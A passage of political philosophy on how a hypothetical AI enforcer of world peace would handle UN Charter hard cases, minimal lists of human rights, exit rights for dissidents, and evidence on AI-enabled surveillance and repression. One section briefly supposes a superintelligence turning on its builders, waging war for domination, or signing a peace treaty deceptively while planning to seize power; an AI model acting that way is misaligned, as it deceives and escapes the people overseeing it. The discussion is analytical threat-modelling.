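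Next, a revolt breaks out in the theocracy's capital, and its rulers invite an allied army to help put it down. Under the Definition, foreign troops who enter with a government's consent become aggressors only if they break the terms of that consent or stay past the agreed time, so the enforcer would apparently let the ally in. Under the Nicaragua judgment, it would also have to stop the republic from arming the rebels. The government could then use foreign soldiers against its own people, who could get no weapons from abroad. Mill's rule, which lets outsiders intervene to counter other outsiders' interference, would treat the two sides more equally.

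Even the rule about consent fails if nobody knows whose consent counts. Half the theocracy's cabinet might join the rebels and invite the republic's army, while the other half invites the ally. The Charter has no procedure for choosing between two governments of the same country.

In a third case, the republic detects the theocracy fuelling its missiles and wants to destroy them before they are launched. Article 51 permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Read literally, this means the republic must wait. Some lawyers argue that the article preserves an older right to strike when an attack is imminent, because it calls self-defence "inherent". Under the Definition, whoever strikes first is presumed to be the aggressor, but the Council may weigh the circumstances.

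An enforcer that could shoot down every missile in flight would not have to resolve this, since it could forbid the republic's strike and wait. If it could stop the missiles only on the ground, it would face the same choice as the republic. Let *p* be the chance that the theocracy is about to attack, and suppose that an attack would do 100 times as much harm as wrongly disabling missiles during an exercise. An enforcer that minimised expected harm would act whenever 100*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above about 1 percent. At that threshold, 99 of every 100 countries it disarmed would not have been planning an attack. A higher threshold would spare more of them but let more attacks through. The Charter bans threats as well as force, but it gives no guidance on where to set the threshold.

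The fourth case is a cyberattack that shuts down the republic's power grid for three weeks in winter. Article 2(4) does not define force. Article 41 lists the interruption of postal, telegraphic, radio and other communications among measures that do not involve armed force, so the drafters evidently did not think that cutting a country off was force in itself. But the Court's test supports treating the attack as force if the blackout kills two thousand people, because bombing the power stations could have had the same effect. If the malware instead erases every bank record and nobody dies, the comparison with bombing fails, although the damage to the republic may be just as great.

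The enforcer would also have to decide who was responsible, though it could restore the electricity first. The Court found no clear evidence that the United States had enough control over the contras for them to count as acting on its behalf. Hackers who take the theocracy's money but choose their own targets would raise the same question.

Finally, the theocracy sends forty police officers into a mountain valley that both countries claim. They arrest some smugglers and set up a customs post, and nobody fires a shot. The Definition mainly concerns armed forces, and the Council may disregard minor incidents. The theocracy says it is enforcing its own law on its own land. If the enforcer ignores the post because it is small, the theocracy can set up another in the next valley a year later and keep taking land in steps too small to trigger enforcement. If the enforcer removes the police, it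 has in effect ruled that the valley belongs to the republic, at least for now.

Article 40 offers a partial solution. It lets the Council order provisional measures that leave each side's claims intact, so the enforcer could send everyone back to where they were last month and refer the dispute to arbitration. This is a sensible first step, but it favours whoever was there on the chosen date. Chinese police landing in Taiwan would raise a harder version of the same problem. The Definition uses the word "state" without regard to recognition or UN membership, so Taiwan's absence from the UN would not settle whether it is a state, but the Definition gives no other test for statehood.

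### What changes when enforcement is certain

The secession, the rival invitations and the disputed valley all raise questions that the Charter leaves to politics: which groups are states, who governs them, and where their borders lie. The Security Council can avoid answering them by calling for talks, passing an ambiguous resolution or doing nothing, and the dispute may cool or go to a court. An enforcer that could remove the police at once would be making a choice even if it did nothing, because both sides would know that the theocracy held the valley with the enforcer's permission.

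Ambiguity also helped governments agree on the rules. In the negotiations over the 1974 Definition, landlocked states wanted the clause on blockades to cover their routes to the sea. Other delegations worried that protecting a coastal state's fish stocks against foreign fleets might count as aggression. Wilmshurst recounts that the delegates dealt with both complaints by adding notes to a committee's report, and that many governments stated their own interpretations. Each could support the text without accepting everyone else's reading of it. But an enforcer can act on only one reading at a time. If governments had to settle every reading in advance, some that signed the Charter would probably refuse to approve the enforcer's instructions.

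Guaranteed enforcement would also have large benefits. A fait accompli works when the victim would rather lose a hillside than start a war. If the enforcer returned the hillside by evening without casualties, states would have little reason to take it, and an officer who seized it to impress superiors would visibly fail. Ending the veto would matter even more to a country such as Ukraine, because the rule against invasion would finally be enforced against its most powerful neighbour. For the same reason, the five permanent members have the most to lose, and a state that built the enforcer might write a veto for itself into the code. The most important question about the order would then be who should take over the Council's role.

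Existing borders would harden, since a country would have little reason to negotiate over land that the enforcer protected for it. The enforcer would also need a date after which it treats conquests as void. The Allies in effect used 1928, which left the European empires with what they had already taken. Mulder sees this as a large part of the pact's appeal to its Western signatories, and Hathaway and Shapiro acknowledge it briefly in their book. If the enforcer counted only conquests made after it began work, Russia would keep whatever Ukrainian land it held on that day. If it counted conquests from January 1, 2022, its first task would be to remove Russian troops from land taken since then, but not from Crimea, which Russia annexed in 2014. Earlier dates would reopen many other settlements, including some that the people living under them now prefer.

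Governments would also become harder to overthrow. States have often broken the rule against arming foreign rebels, and some uprisings have depended on those weapons. Perfect enforcement would end that help, but the rule on consent would still let rulers invite an ally's troops. The designers could reduce this bias toward governments by forbidding outside force on either side of a civil conflict, which would be stricter than the Charter.

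### A peace treaty for superintelligence

All of this assumes that an enforcer already exists and follows the rules. A group of academics and peacebuilders has drafted a Universal Global Peace Treaty that would build on the Charter before then, while states are still competing to develop superintelligence. Its supporters worry that a state might use a superintelligence to wage war for world domination, or that a superintelligence might wage such a war on its own behalf, perhaps after turning on the state that built it.

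The treaty would commit its parties not to declare or wage war on one another, including nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber war and any war that uses superintelligence. Under an optional protocol, a peace commission would arbitrate civil wars. The drafters suggest that the treaty take effect once 40 states ratify it. A companion convention would ban cyberweapons and superintelligent weapons, including their development and possession.

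Supporters expect the treaty to work partly through reputation. They cite archival research that found Britain and the United States joined the 1949 Geneva Conventions out of both self-interest and concern for how others would see them. As more states signed, each would have less reason to fear its rivals' AI projects or attack them first. The treaty might also influence a superintelligence directly, by giving it evidence that peace is part of what humanity wants.

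The effect on governments is plausible but modest. The treaty would treat a war as a breach that the UN could enforce under Article 2 of the Charter, but Article 2 only sets out duties. The means of enforcing them are in Chapter VII, where the veto applies, so the treaty would be weakest against the great powers most likely to build a superintelligence.

The effect on the AI is much more doubtful. Fear of disapproval would not restrain an AI that needed nothing from anyone. The treaty could still guide an AI that already cared what people wanted, but such an AI could learn that people prefer peace without a treaty. Maas and Olasunkanmi's treaty-following agents differ because developers would build compliance into them. Supporters of the peace treaty suggest inviting a young superintelligence to sign it as a gesture of goodwill. The signature would be weak evidence of the AI's intentions,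 since an AI that planned to seize power later would also have good reason to sign.

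## How short the list of basic rights can be

The UN Charter mainly protects states from one another. An enforcer that applied only the Charter's ban on force would guard the theocracy's border and ignore what the police there did to prisoners. Most designers would therefore want to add some basic rights, meaning protections for individuals that the enforcer upholds in every society. Each right takes a decision away from some government, so the designers need a reason for where they end the list.

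### Four lists

The shortest plausible list has one item, a ban on genocide. Rulers who want a lower class to work for them have no reason to destroy it, and they could enslave it without breaking this ban. Rawls's list forbids slavery and protects subsistence and some freedom of religion. But it includes no right to take part in politics, so a monarch could honour the whole list and give subjects no say in government.

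The philosopher Henry Shue would object to such a monarch. In *Basic Rights* (1980), he calls a right basic if people cannot enjoy any other right without it. One is security from murder, torture, rape and assault. Another is subsistence, which, as Nickel notes in *Poverty and rights*, Shue defines as clean air and water, adequate food, clothing and shelter, and minimal preventive health care. In *Liberty* (2020), a chapter of the anniversary edition, Shue adds political participation and some freedom of movement. He rejects the theory that poor countries can feed their people only by restricting these liberties.

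Shue's list would still let employers pay women half what men earn for the same work, as long as the women had enough to live on. Article 23 of the United Nations' *Universal Declaration of Human Rights* (1948) forbids this. The Declaration's thirty articles also cover fair trials, trade unions, schooling and paid holidays.

| List | What it protects | A practice it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on genocide | The survival of groups | Enslaving a lower class |
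| Rawls's list | Life, subsistence, some liberty, personal property, like treatment of like cases | Denying everyone a say in government |
| Shue's basic rights | Security, subsistence, participation, some freedom of movement | Unequal pay for equal work |
| Universal Declaration | All of these, plus equality and many social rights | Mistreating digital minds, since the rights belong to "all human beings" |

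The lists do not fit neatly inside one another. If Rawls's footnote about Articles 3 to 18 counts as part of his list, then his list guarantees equal rights in divorce, which Shue's may not.

Shue's test makes his list hard to shorten, because he holds that people who lack one basic right do not fully enjoy any of the others. He records an objection from Mark Wicclair that people could enjoy a right not to be tortured even where nobody guaranteed them food. *What Does It Mean To Enjoy Something As a Right?* (Yonehara 2021) discusses another counterexample, from Thomas Pogge. A defender of Shue could answer that a starving person may submit to almost anything for a meal. That is a good answer in a country with ordinary police, but an enforcer that could stop every torturer would protect hungry people as reliably as anyone else. Food would still belong on the list, because starvation is terrible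 in itself, but participation would need a separate defence.

Woodward (2002), in *Shue on Basic Rights*, argues that Shue's view implies a duty to set up a world government, whose coercive power would undermine some of the rights it was meant to guarantee. An AI enforcer would have the same problem, and each added right would give it more to inspect.

### Reasons to keep the list short

Michael Ignatieff, a historian of human rights, wanted to concentrate on protecting people from torture, beatings, killing and rape. He argued that rights can win universal assent only if they demand very little, and called this kind of minimalism "the most we can hope for". Joshua Cohen, in *Minimalism About Human Rights* (2004), rejects a list that short, although he also wants one shorter than a liberal constitution. (He is not the Cohen who wrote *What Toleration Is*.)

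Cohen mentions several practical arguments for a very short list. A long list may use up the money and attention available for monitoring, replace political judgment with rigid legal claims, and let outsiders override a people's decisions in the name of rights. A powerful enforcer would mostly remove the worry about monitoring but make the worry about outsiders worse. If the list included fair wages, for example, a state that directed the enforcer could use a wage dispute as a pretext for interfering with a rival.

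Cohen's case for a moderately short list has three parts. First, if a society makes decisions through a process that represents its members' interests and opinions, and avoids gross violations of their other fundamental interests, outsiders should not hold it to a liberal standard that its members reject. Second, people often have a duty to obey laws that are not fully just, and where they do, outsiders should be reluctant to press for change and even more reluctant to use force. Third, reasonable people disagree about justice, and refusing to tolerate a society shows disrespect to the members who identify with it. Cohen concludes that an Islamic democracy that restricted who could hold office might be unjust without violating human rights.

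But Cohen denies that these reasons justify a list as short as Ignatieff's. A people does not govern itself if its rulers never ask what it wants, so an appeal to self-determination requires some representation for everyone. Cohen bases human rights on membership, which requires a society's institutions to give due consideration to each person's interests. Rawls includes a similar requirement in his tests of decency, but he does not make it a human right.

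Cohen also warns against building the list from the beliefs that existing traditions share. The Catholic Church once taught that error has no rights, then endorsed religious freedom at the Second Vatican Council in the 1960s by reinterpreting its doctrine of human dignity. A list of shared beliefs drawn up in 1950 would have left religious freedom out. Cohen sketches how other traditions could support rights on their own terms. A Confucian might argue that people cannot fulfil their duties to their families if they are enslaved or destitute, and a Muslim might argue that human interpreters of God's law are fallible and should leave final judgment to God. These sketches show that such support is possible, but not that the theocracy's clerics will ever give it.

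### What a short list leaves out

The philosopher Allen Buchanan thinks Rawls's list is far too short. It seems to allow a hereditary caste that lives barely above subsistence, and a government that keeps women out of school and politics and mostly confines them to their homes. Cuffaro (2007), in *Which Rights are Basic Rights?*, replies that Rawls understands subsistence to include general economic means, and that Articles 3 to 18 include freedom of movement and equal rights in marriage.

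Cuffaro's reply works fairly well against poverty and confinement, if Rawls meant the footnote to have that much weight. It does not work against political exclusion, because the Declaration's political rights are in Article 21. Cuffaro suggests that Rawls might accept the part of that article that guarantees equal access to public service, but this is hard to reconcile with Kazanistan, where only Muslims may hold the highest offices.

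In *Is there a Human Right to Democracy?*, Joshua Cohen defends leaving full democracy off the list. He thinks justice requires democracy but human rights require less. Lever (2017) has long been uncomfortable with this claim, though she attributes her discomfort mainly to gaps in our understanding of rights. Buchanan objects more specifically that a society can give everyone's good some weight while giving some people's very little. For example, the theocracy's judges could hear a women's council every year and almost entirely discount its objections.

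Leaving full equality off the list is easier to defend than leaving off every form of participation. Women who can organise and complain without reprisals have some chance of winning equal inheritance, so a right to be heard could reduce the number of things the enforcer has to impose. It would also be one of the hardest rights to enforce, because the enforcer could confirm by camera that a council met but would have to judge whether anyone in power had listened.

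### Whether the world already agrees on human rights

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, proposed human rights as a possible standard for AI in general. He argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that designers should look for fair principles that people with different beliefs can endorse, rather than the one true morality. Even a designer who had found the true morality could not expect to persuade everyone of it, so building it into a powerful AI would mean imposing it on those who disagreed.

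Gabriel borrows Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principles for different moral or religious reasons. Human rights are a natural candidate for a global consensus of this kind. Some people accept them because they think life is sacred, others because they see a contract between citizens and the state, and others because rights have a good record of reducing harm. Gabriel cites justifications for human rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought.

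There is evidence that states agree on human rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Rights* reports that three quarters of the world's countries have ratified the major human rights treaties. At a 1993 conference in Vienna, governments declared that all human rights are universal and indivisible. One of the main treaties, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, lets governments suspend most rights in an emergency that threatens the nation, but never the right to life, freedom of thought and religion, or the bans on torture, slavery and retroactive criminal laws. Designers of a minimal order could copy this short list and point out that states had already accepted it.

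The evidence against a consensus is also substantial. In 1947 the board of the American Anthropological Association warned that the planned Universal Declaration of Human Rights might state only Western values, although the association now promotes human rights. In the 1990s Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew and others appealed to "Asian values" such as family, social harmony and respect for leaders. They wanted to give less weight to fundamental freedoms and democratic participation, and in some cases to women's rights, but not to abolish human rights. Governments can also join a treaty with reservations that change its legal effect for them.

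Much of this disagreement concerns the rights that separate Shue's list and the Declaration from Rawls's, which is some evidence that a short list could win wider support. But a government risks little by ratifying a treaty that nobody can enforce. A ruler who signed a ban on torture to look respectable might refuse to sign it again if an AI were going to enforce it. Ratification also reflects the views of governments, not those of their prisoners, who might well welcome the AI.

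Gabriel is cautious about his own proposal. He notes that rights against harm have wide support but give an AI little guidance about what to pursue. Rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support. Human rights also mainly govern what states owe individuals, so it is unclear what they require of an AI. He cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics that found convergence on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but deep disagreement about what they meant. Companies had written the largest share of the documents, and Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America had little part in the debate. He concludes that talk of a consensus on AI may be premature.

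In 2023 Anthropic took some of the principles it used to train its Claude models from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. One was to prefer responses that support freedom, equality and a sense of brotherhood. This wording comes from Article 1, which Rawls set aside as a liberal aspiration. The choice matters little in a chatbot that people can ignore, but an AI that enforced the global order and was trained on the same principle would have grounds to rewrite a theocracy's family law.

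### What "torture" and "slavery" cover

Simpson (2021), in *Minimalism, Determinacy, and Human Rights*, argues that a short list of rights would give clearer answers, which adds to the familiar arguments from feasibility and wide acceptance. But even a list that banned only torture and slavery could be unclear if, like the Universal Declaration, it defined neither word.

Suppose the republic keeps a gang leader alone in a cell for 23 hours a day, for eight years, because he used to order killings from the prison yard. Nobody hits him, but he begins to hallucinate. This may not be torture if torture requires an intention to cause suffering, since the guards only want to keep him from talking to his gang, but it probably is if severe and foreseeable suffering is enough. The UN's prison rules of 2015 prohibit solitary confinement for more than 15 days in a row, and an enforcer that adopted this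 limit would have to let some prisoners in the United States out of isolation. The Convention against Torture of 1984, however, excludes pain that arises only from lawful sanctions from its definition of torture. Read literally, that exclusion would protect both the republic's isolation cells and the theocracy's floggings, as long as statutes authorized them.

Prison labour raises the same difficulty for slavery. The Thirteenth Amendment to the United States Constitution bans slavery and involuntary servitude except as punishment for a crime, while the Declaration bans slavery in all its forms. If every conviction made forced labour acceptable, the theocracy could staff its mines by convicting more people of blasphemy, but if none did, a republic that makes burglars work in the prison laundry would be practising slavery. Most people would want a test in between, based on whether the trial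 was fair, how serious the crime was and who profits from the work. To apply that test, the enforcer would have to review a country's whole criminal law under a rule that mentions only slavery.

A ruler may need no force to control people who are trained from childhood. Suppose a temple takes in boys at the age of four, teaches them that anyone who leaves will be damned, and has them serve without pay for life. The doors are never locked, and at thirty the men say they are happy. Buchanan makes a similar point with Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whose society rests mainly on conditioning rather than force. The temple practices slavery only if the definition goes beyond ownership and compulsion to include shaping people so that they can't seriously consider leaving, and by that definition many strict religious families may practice it too. The Declaration supports both sides, since Article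 18 protects the freedom to change one's religion and Article 26 gives parents a prior right to choose their children's education. An enforcer could at least make sure that every child learned that other ways of life exist, though the temple's leaders would object that this is also indoctrination.

The largest question is whether the bans should cover digital minds, if any of them can suffer. Suppose a company in the republic runs ten million copies of a program that works without pay, cannot quit and, during training, goes through states that may resemble pain. If the copies suffer, the company may hold more slaves than any empire in history. A ban on "slavery" does not settle whether they suffer or are software that feels nothing, and the theocracy and the republic might disagree about this for religious reasons. Designers who extended the bans to digital minds would also have to ask whether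 the enforcer, which works without pay and may not be free to stop, was itself enslaved.

### From a violation to a response

A minimal order could recognise more rights than it used force to protect, though arguments about the length of the list often assume that every violation justifies force. For example, the enforcer might publish a report on unequal pay, restrict trade with a government that jailed peaceful critics, rescue a prisoner from torture, and remove a government only for mass killing or enslavement. Joshua Cohen describes a similar range of responses, from monitoring through sanctions to force, and says that the society itself usually has the first responsibility for putting rights into practice. Rawls also reserves intervention for grave cases.

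Rescue would be much easier than it is today. Human armies can rarely free a political prisoner without fighting the government that holds her, but a sufficiently powerful AI might free her and leave the government in place. But even a report could do harm, because if everyone trusted the AI's findings, a critical report might bring down a government as surely as sanctions would.

The enforcer would notice almost every violation, so it would need to decide how serious one must be before it intervenes. Human rights bodies have never needed a precise threshold, since they cannot investigate most of the complaints they receive. Suppose the theocracy has 40 million people and its officials unlawfully beat one in a thousand of them each year. An enforcer that responded to every beating would intervene 40,000 times a year, or about 110 times a day, and would in effect be running the police. Article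 8 of the Declaration gives victims a right to a remedy from their own national courts. The enforcer could limit its interventions by waiting for those courts to act, unless the harm was severe and irreversible or the courts were protecting the officials responsible.

It would also need a standard of proof, because even a very accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. Suppose the enforcer checks 200 countries every month for secret mass killing, never misses a real case, and raises a false alarm in one check out of a thousand. It would raise an average of 2.4 false alarms a year. If a real case began once every two years, about 83 percent of its alarms would be false.

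How much proof the enforcer should require depends on the response. As with the theocracy's missiles, an enforcer that minimised expected harm could act on weak evidence when a mistake would do little damage, for example by sending inspectors. But if removing an innocent government would do three times as much harm as removing a guilty one would prevent, the enforcer should try inspection and rescue first, and remove the government only if it is more than 75 percent sure of its guilt.

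This reasoning is dangerous because it lets the enforcer act on less evidence when the accusation is worse. If the alleged killing were 300 times worse, the enforcer could remove the government when the charge was only about 1 percent likely to be true. Exiles who wanted to overthrow the theocracy would then do best to accuse it of the worst crime they could think of and forge the evidence. Designers could prevent this by setting a minimum level of proof for removing a government, whatever the charge, and letting the enforcer rescue people on weaker evidence, though some people would still die while it waited for proof that the killings were real.

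## Dissidents and minorities inside tolerated societies

A person can badly want to leave a country whose government violates none of the basic rights. Suppose the theocracy reforms enough to pass all of Rawls's tests of decency. Samira, a schoolteacher with a young daughter, stops believing that the clerics speak for God, and says so. Nobody arrests her, but she loses her job because state schools employ only believers. If her marriage ends, the family courts will give her daughter to her husband, because he still believes.

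If a woman in a tolerated theocracy loses her faith and objects to one of its rules, Rawls's theory entitles her to a hearing, but only through a group. In this example, the theocracy has councils for women and for minority faiths, but none for people who have lost their faith. She could go to the women's council, but its members are all believers. Even if they take up her case, the judges may keep the rule.

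Samira may also emigrate, but no other country has to let her in, and asylum is unlikely. The Refugee Convention of 1951 covers people with a well-founded fear of persecution, and a lost job and a biased custody court may not amount to that. Dissidents' claims to asylum weaken as the theocracy treats them better. An enforcer that applied Rawls's principles would leave Samira with a hearing and a right to emigrate, but she would probably lose the hearing and have no country to move to.

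### Whether freedom to leave is enough

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas thinks that freedom to leave is the main protection a group owes its members. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he argues from freedom of association that people may live together on any terms they accept, including very illiberal ones, as long as nobody forces them to stay. Leaving may mean losing a great deal, but he denies that this makes someone unfree to leave. This view would suit a minimal order, because the enforcer would only have to check that nobody was being forced to stay.

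A Canadian case shows how much people can lose by leaving a religious community, even when they are free to leave. Hutterites are Christians who own all their property in common. When a Hutterite colony expelled members who had joined another church, the expelled members sued for a share of its assets, and in 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada refused. They had been free to change their religion, but they lost everything they had worked for when they did.

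Brian Barry, in *Culture and Equality* (2001), distinguishes the losses from leaving a group that a state should leave alone from those it should prevent or offset. Someone who leaves a church loses its sacraments, and no state could change that. Her friends may shun her, and they are entitled to choose their friends. But an employer who dismisses her for leaving is using power over her livelihood to punish a change of belief. By this test, Samira has no claim against a mother who stops answering the phone, but she has a strong one against the schools. The test is harder to apply to her daughter, because a child is neither a benefit of membership nor a friend who can decide for herself.

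Susan Moller Okin objected in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that the people who most need to leave are often the least able to. In many traditional groups, girls get less schooling than boys, marry young and learn that good women defer to men. A woman who has reason to leave may therefore lack the money, skills and confidence to do so. Okin also thought it unfair to offer leaving as the only remedy, since many women want to keep their religion and families but change the rules. Leaders also have little reason to listen to women who they know cannot leave.

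Kukathas recognizes that leaving is harder for some people than for others. In *Exit, freedom and gender*, Kukathas (2013) accepts that the role and scope of the right to exit depend on the group, the surrounding society and the status of the person leaving. In a 1992 essay, he also wrote that a substantial freedom to leave requires a wider society that is open to people who do. A Hutterite who leaves his community is still in Canada, where he is already a citizen. The theocracy has no wider society around it, only other countries with their own borders. So even on Kukathas's terms, a right to leave protects Samira much less than it protects a Hutterite.

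In *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability*, Zucker (2022) argues that theorists see only two options, intervention and exit, because they overlook the state's part in making women and girls vulnerable. An enforcer could play a similar part. If it guards the theocracy's border, it is already one of the causes of Samira's situation, and it could do a good deal to help her without rewriting the family law.

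### The parts of an exit right

| What Samira needs | What an enforcer could supply | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Information about other countries and how to reach them | A channel that no government can block or monitor | Little in law, but censorship would stop working on anyone who used it |
| Documents, including her diploma and her daughter's birth certificate | Its own travel papers and certified copies | Rulers would lose the power to delay or refuse |
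| Money for the journey and the first year | A grant or loan | Nothing, unless she also claims a share of the family's property |
| A society that will take her | Payments to willing countries, or a quota for all of them | The receiving society would have to admit strangers |
| Her daughter | A neutral custody hearing, or guaranteed visits | The theocracy's family courts would lose the last word |

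The enforcer could supply information, papers and money without changing the theocracy's laws on religion or marriage. The clerics would still object to the information, and they might be right that a channel to the outside would change their society more than a new divorce law would. The enforcer could limit the intrusion by giving information only to adults who ask for it.

Finding places for emigrants is mostly a problem for other societies. Suppose one in a thousand of the theocracy's 40 million people leaves each year. If the republic has 10 million people and takes all 40,000, its population grows by 0.4 percent a year, which a rich country could manage. But if a tenth of the theocracy wants to leave as soon as it is allowed to, four million people need homes. Requiring countries to accept a quota would then override the republic's control of its own borders, and it could ruin a small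 monastic society that had to admit a few hundred unbelievers. Paying willing countries would be less intrusive, though there might be some emigrants no country would take even if paid. The enforcer could house them in its own territory, but it would then have to govern them, which a minimal order is meant to avoid.

An exit right conflicts with toleration most directly when children are involved. If Samira has to leave her daughter behind, she will probably stay, and the theocracy can keep most mothers without forbidding anyone to emigrate. If the enforcer lets her take the girl, it overrules a court and a father who may be a good parent. Existing law would not help her much. Under the Hague Convention of 1980 on child abduction, countries normally return a child whom one parent has wrongfully taken abroad, so that the courts where the child lived can decide custody, and in this case those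 courts favour the believing parent. A panel with members from both societies could hear the case without applying a religious test. That would be a real intrusion into the theocracy's family law, but without it the exit right would mainly help people with no children.

Leaving may not protect Samira. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2026) describes governments that use spyware, online harassment and disinformation against exiled journalists, dissidents and diaspora communities. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) describes a case in which OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to debug a social media monitoring tool. The users had also drafted promotional material about sending the tool's output to Chinese embassies and to agents watching protests abroad. An enforcer could reasonably treat such operations as cross-border attacks. It would have more trouble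 making that case if the theocracy left Samira alone and fired her brother instead.

Her departure also affects the people who stay. The economist Albert Hirschman pointed out in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when the most dissatisfied members leave, an organisation may lose the people most likely to improve it. The clerics might therefore willingly pay for her to leave. But exit can also strengthen protest. Hirschman later argued that it did so in East Germany in 1989, when mass emigration encouraged people who had stayed to march.

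### How enforced peace can protect rulers

Most people in Samira's position will stay, because leaving would mean losing their parents, children or language. Being able to change their government therefore matters more to them than being able to leave. Enforced peace ends invasions and the supply of foreign arms to rebels, but it may also end revolt.

Whether an uprising can succeed depends on what the enforcer does when it begins. If the enforcer stays out, the side with automated police will usually win. If it disables weapons on both sides, the size of each side will matter more, which helps a popular movement. If it treats the government as the lawful holder of force and disarms only the rebels, no revolt can succeed. Designers who simply told an AI to keep the peace and leave policing to national governments might get this last result without intending it.

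Rulers have also needed people willing to carry out their orders. In Manila in 1986, soldiers refused to fire on the crowds blocking their way, and President Ferdinand Marcos fled the country. A government that polices with machines doesn't depend on its soldiers' willingness to obey. A minimal order could therefore make the theocracy's rulers safer than any past government, even if the enforcer never took their side.

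### Evidence on AI and repression

There is already some evidence on whether AI makes revolt less likely. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied facial recognition in China, using data from before the current generation of language models. They searched almost three million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases of facial recognition by police and other security agencies. They matched these purchases with 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, and found that local agencies bought more of the technology in the quarter after unrest.

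Beraja and colleagues used the weather to test whether the purchases worked, because places with more unrest bought more facial recognition, which made a direct comparison unreliable. When protests are breaking out elsewhere in China, local weather such as thunderstorms affects whether one happens in a given city, and the police cannot control it. Where security agencies had one standard deviation more facial recognition, weather that favours unrest had about a quarter less effect. Where they had also bought cameras, the effect fell by about half. Purchases by bodies such as banks, hospitals and schools made no detectable difference, so the explanation is probably not that better-run cities buy more software.

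The estimate for facial recognition alone is imprecise. In two of its four versions, it narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 5 percent level. Beraja and colleagues also do not think China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

More recent work supports their main finding. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, used computer vision to find cameras in 8.2 million street images of China and linked them to 136,330 protests. Cities with facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Cameras alone were associated with fewer protests only within about 200 metres, and there were signs that some protests moved a little further away. The paper's explanation is that facial recognition lets the police find organisers before a protest grows. These are associations, and cities that buy facial recognition may also repress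 people in other ways.

Surveillance can also silence people who would never have organised anything. For *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, Karpa (2026) ran a survey experiment with 5,025 people in Kazakhstan in November 2023. Some read a reminder that the government might see what they did online, some read a promise that encryption would keep their answers confidential, and the rest read neither. The reminder reduced the response rate to politically sensitive questions by 3.3 percentage points. The drop was 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media and 0.9 points among everyone else. The promise of confidentiality had no detectable effect.

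Living under surveillance could have a much larger effect than one sentence about it in a survey. The difference between the two groups matters for Samira because an uncensored channel would tell her more about the world, but people who know more may also be quicker to see when speaking is dangerous. If the enforcer promised to protect her from reprisals, she might not believe it until she had seen the enforcer protect someone else.

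Surveillance AI is spreading. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) counted 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, in which firms from 36 countries sold to 136 countries. China accounted for 250 of these deals and the United States for 215. Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy from China in years of domestic unrest, while mature democracies showed no such pattern. Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) cites a March 2026 study that found 11 African governments had spent more than $2 billion on AI surveillance.

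Languages that few officials could read used to give minorities some protection. According to an interview in Global Issues' *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026), state-funded Chinese institutions are building language models in Tibetan and Uyghur to scan text, audio and video for dissent, cultural advocacy or religious activity. A theocracy could use the same tools to monitor a small sect that prays in its own language, while leaving its places of worship open.

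Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that AI systems for detecting dissidents have a weakness that better technology cannot remove. Dissidents, like secret mass killings, are so rare that most of a sensitive system's alarms are false, and these false alarms give innocent people a grievance. A less sensitive system misses real opponents. Citizens also learn to avoid whatever the system looks for, and local officials send their superiors false numbers. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' Covid health codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest, which showed the public that the codes were not used only for health.

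The arithmetic about false alarms is right for the systems it describes, but it does not show that better AI cannot help a government find dissidents. If a government scans a million people to find ten organisers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, it gets about 10,000 false alarms. If it wrongly flags one in ten thousand, it gets about 100, and a police force can investigate 100 people by hand. Language models that read whole conversations might bring error rates down that far. Evasion and dishonest officials are more lasting problems for the government, though it could also use AI to check its officials.

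Iran is Anastasopoulos and Lian's strongest example. The regime had installed AI cameras to catch women without headscarves, but women kept defying the dress code, and in January 2026 millions of people protested in all 31 provinces. Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, which may have killed more than 30,000 people.

An enforcer with even a very short list of basic rights would have stopped the shooting, and the regime might have fallen. A minimal order can help dissidents a great deal against rulers who depend on massacre. But if its list forbids killing and omits surveillance, every ruler has a strong reason to replace killing with surveillance. A government that finds organisers early and quietly denies them jobs or travel would break few of the rules designers have proposed. The theocracy could rule this way for generations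 while honouring Rawls's list. Designers could respond by protecting private communication, which would disrupt the theocracy's way of life far less than a ban on religious law.

### Whether the order shares the blame

If the enforcer helps keep the theocracy's rulers safe, Samira might hold the enforcer's builders partly responsible for what the rulers do to her. Thomas Pogge made a similar argument about the existing international order in *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002). Other countries treat whoever controls a territory as entitled to sell its natural resources and to borrow in its name. Pogge compares this with a gang that overpowers the guards at a warehouse and sells the goods. The gang's buyers do not become the legal owners of the goods, but those who buy a country's oil from a group that overthrew its government do become the legal owners of the oil.

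According to Pogge, these privileges help oppressive rulers buy weapons and soldiers, and they give ambitious officers a reason to attempt a coup. Later governments also inherit the debts. Rich countries helped design these rules and benefit from them, so he concludes that these countries share responsibility for the oppression and poverty that follow.

A defender of the minimal order can reply that protecting a people does not mean endorsing its government. A guard who keeps arsonists away from an apartment block isn't to blame if a tenant mistreats his wife. A bombing campaign would also endanger Samira at least as much as the clerics.

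The reply works for the ban on invasion alone. It works less well if the enforcer also stops foreign aid to rebels, disarms uprisings and does nothing for people who want to leave, because that would close off most of the ways in which oppressed people have escaped. Its builders would then share responsibility for the oppression, even if they sincerely despised the regime. They could reduce that responsibility by helping people leave and by refusing to disarm one side in a civil conflict.

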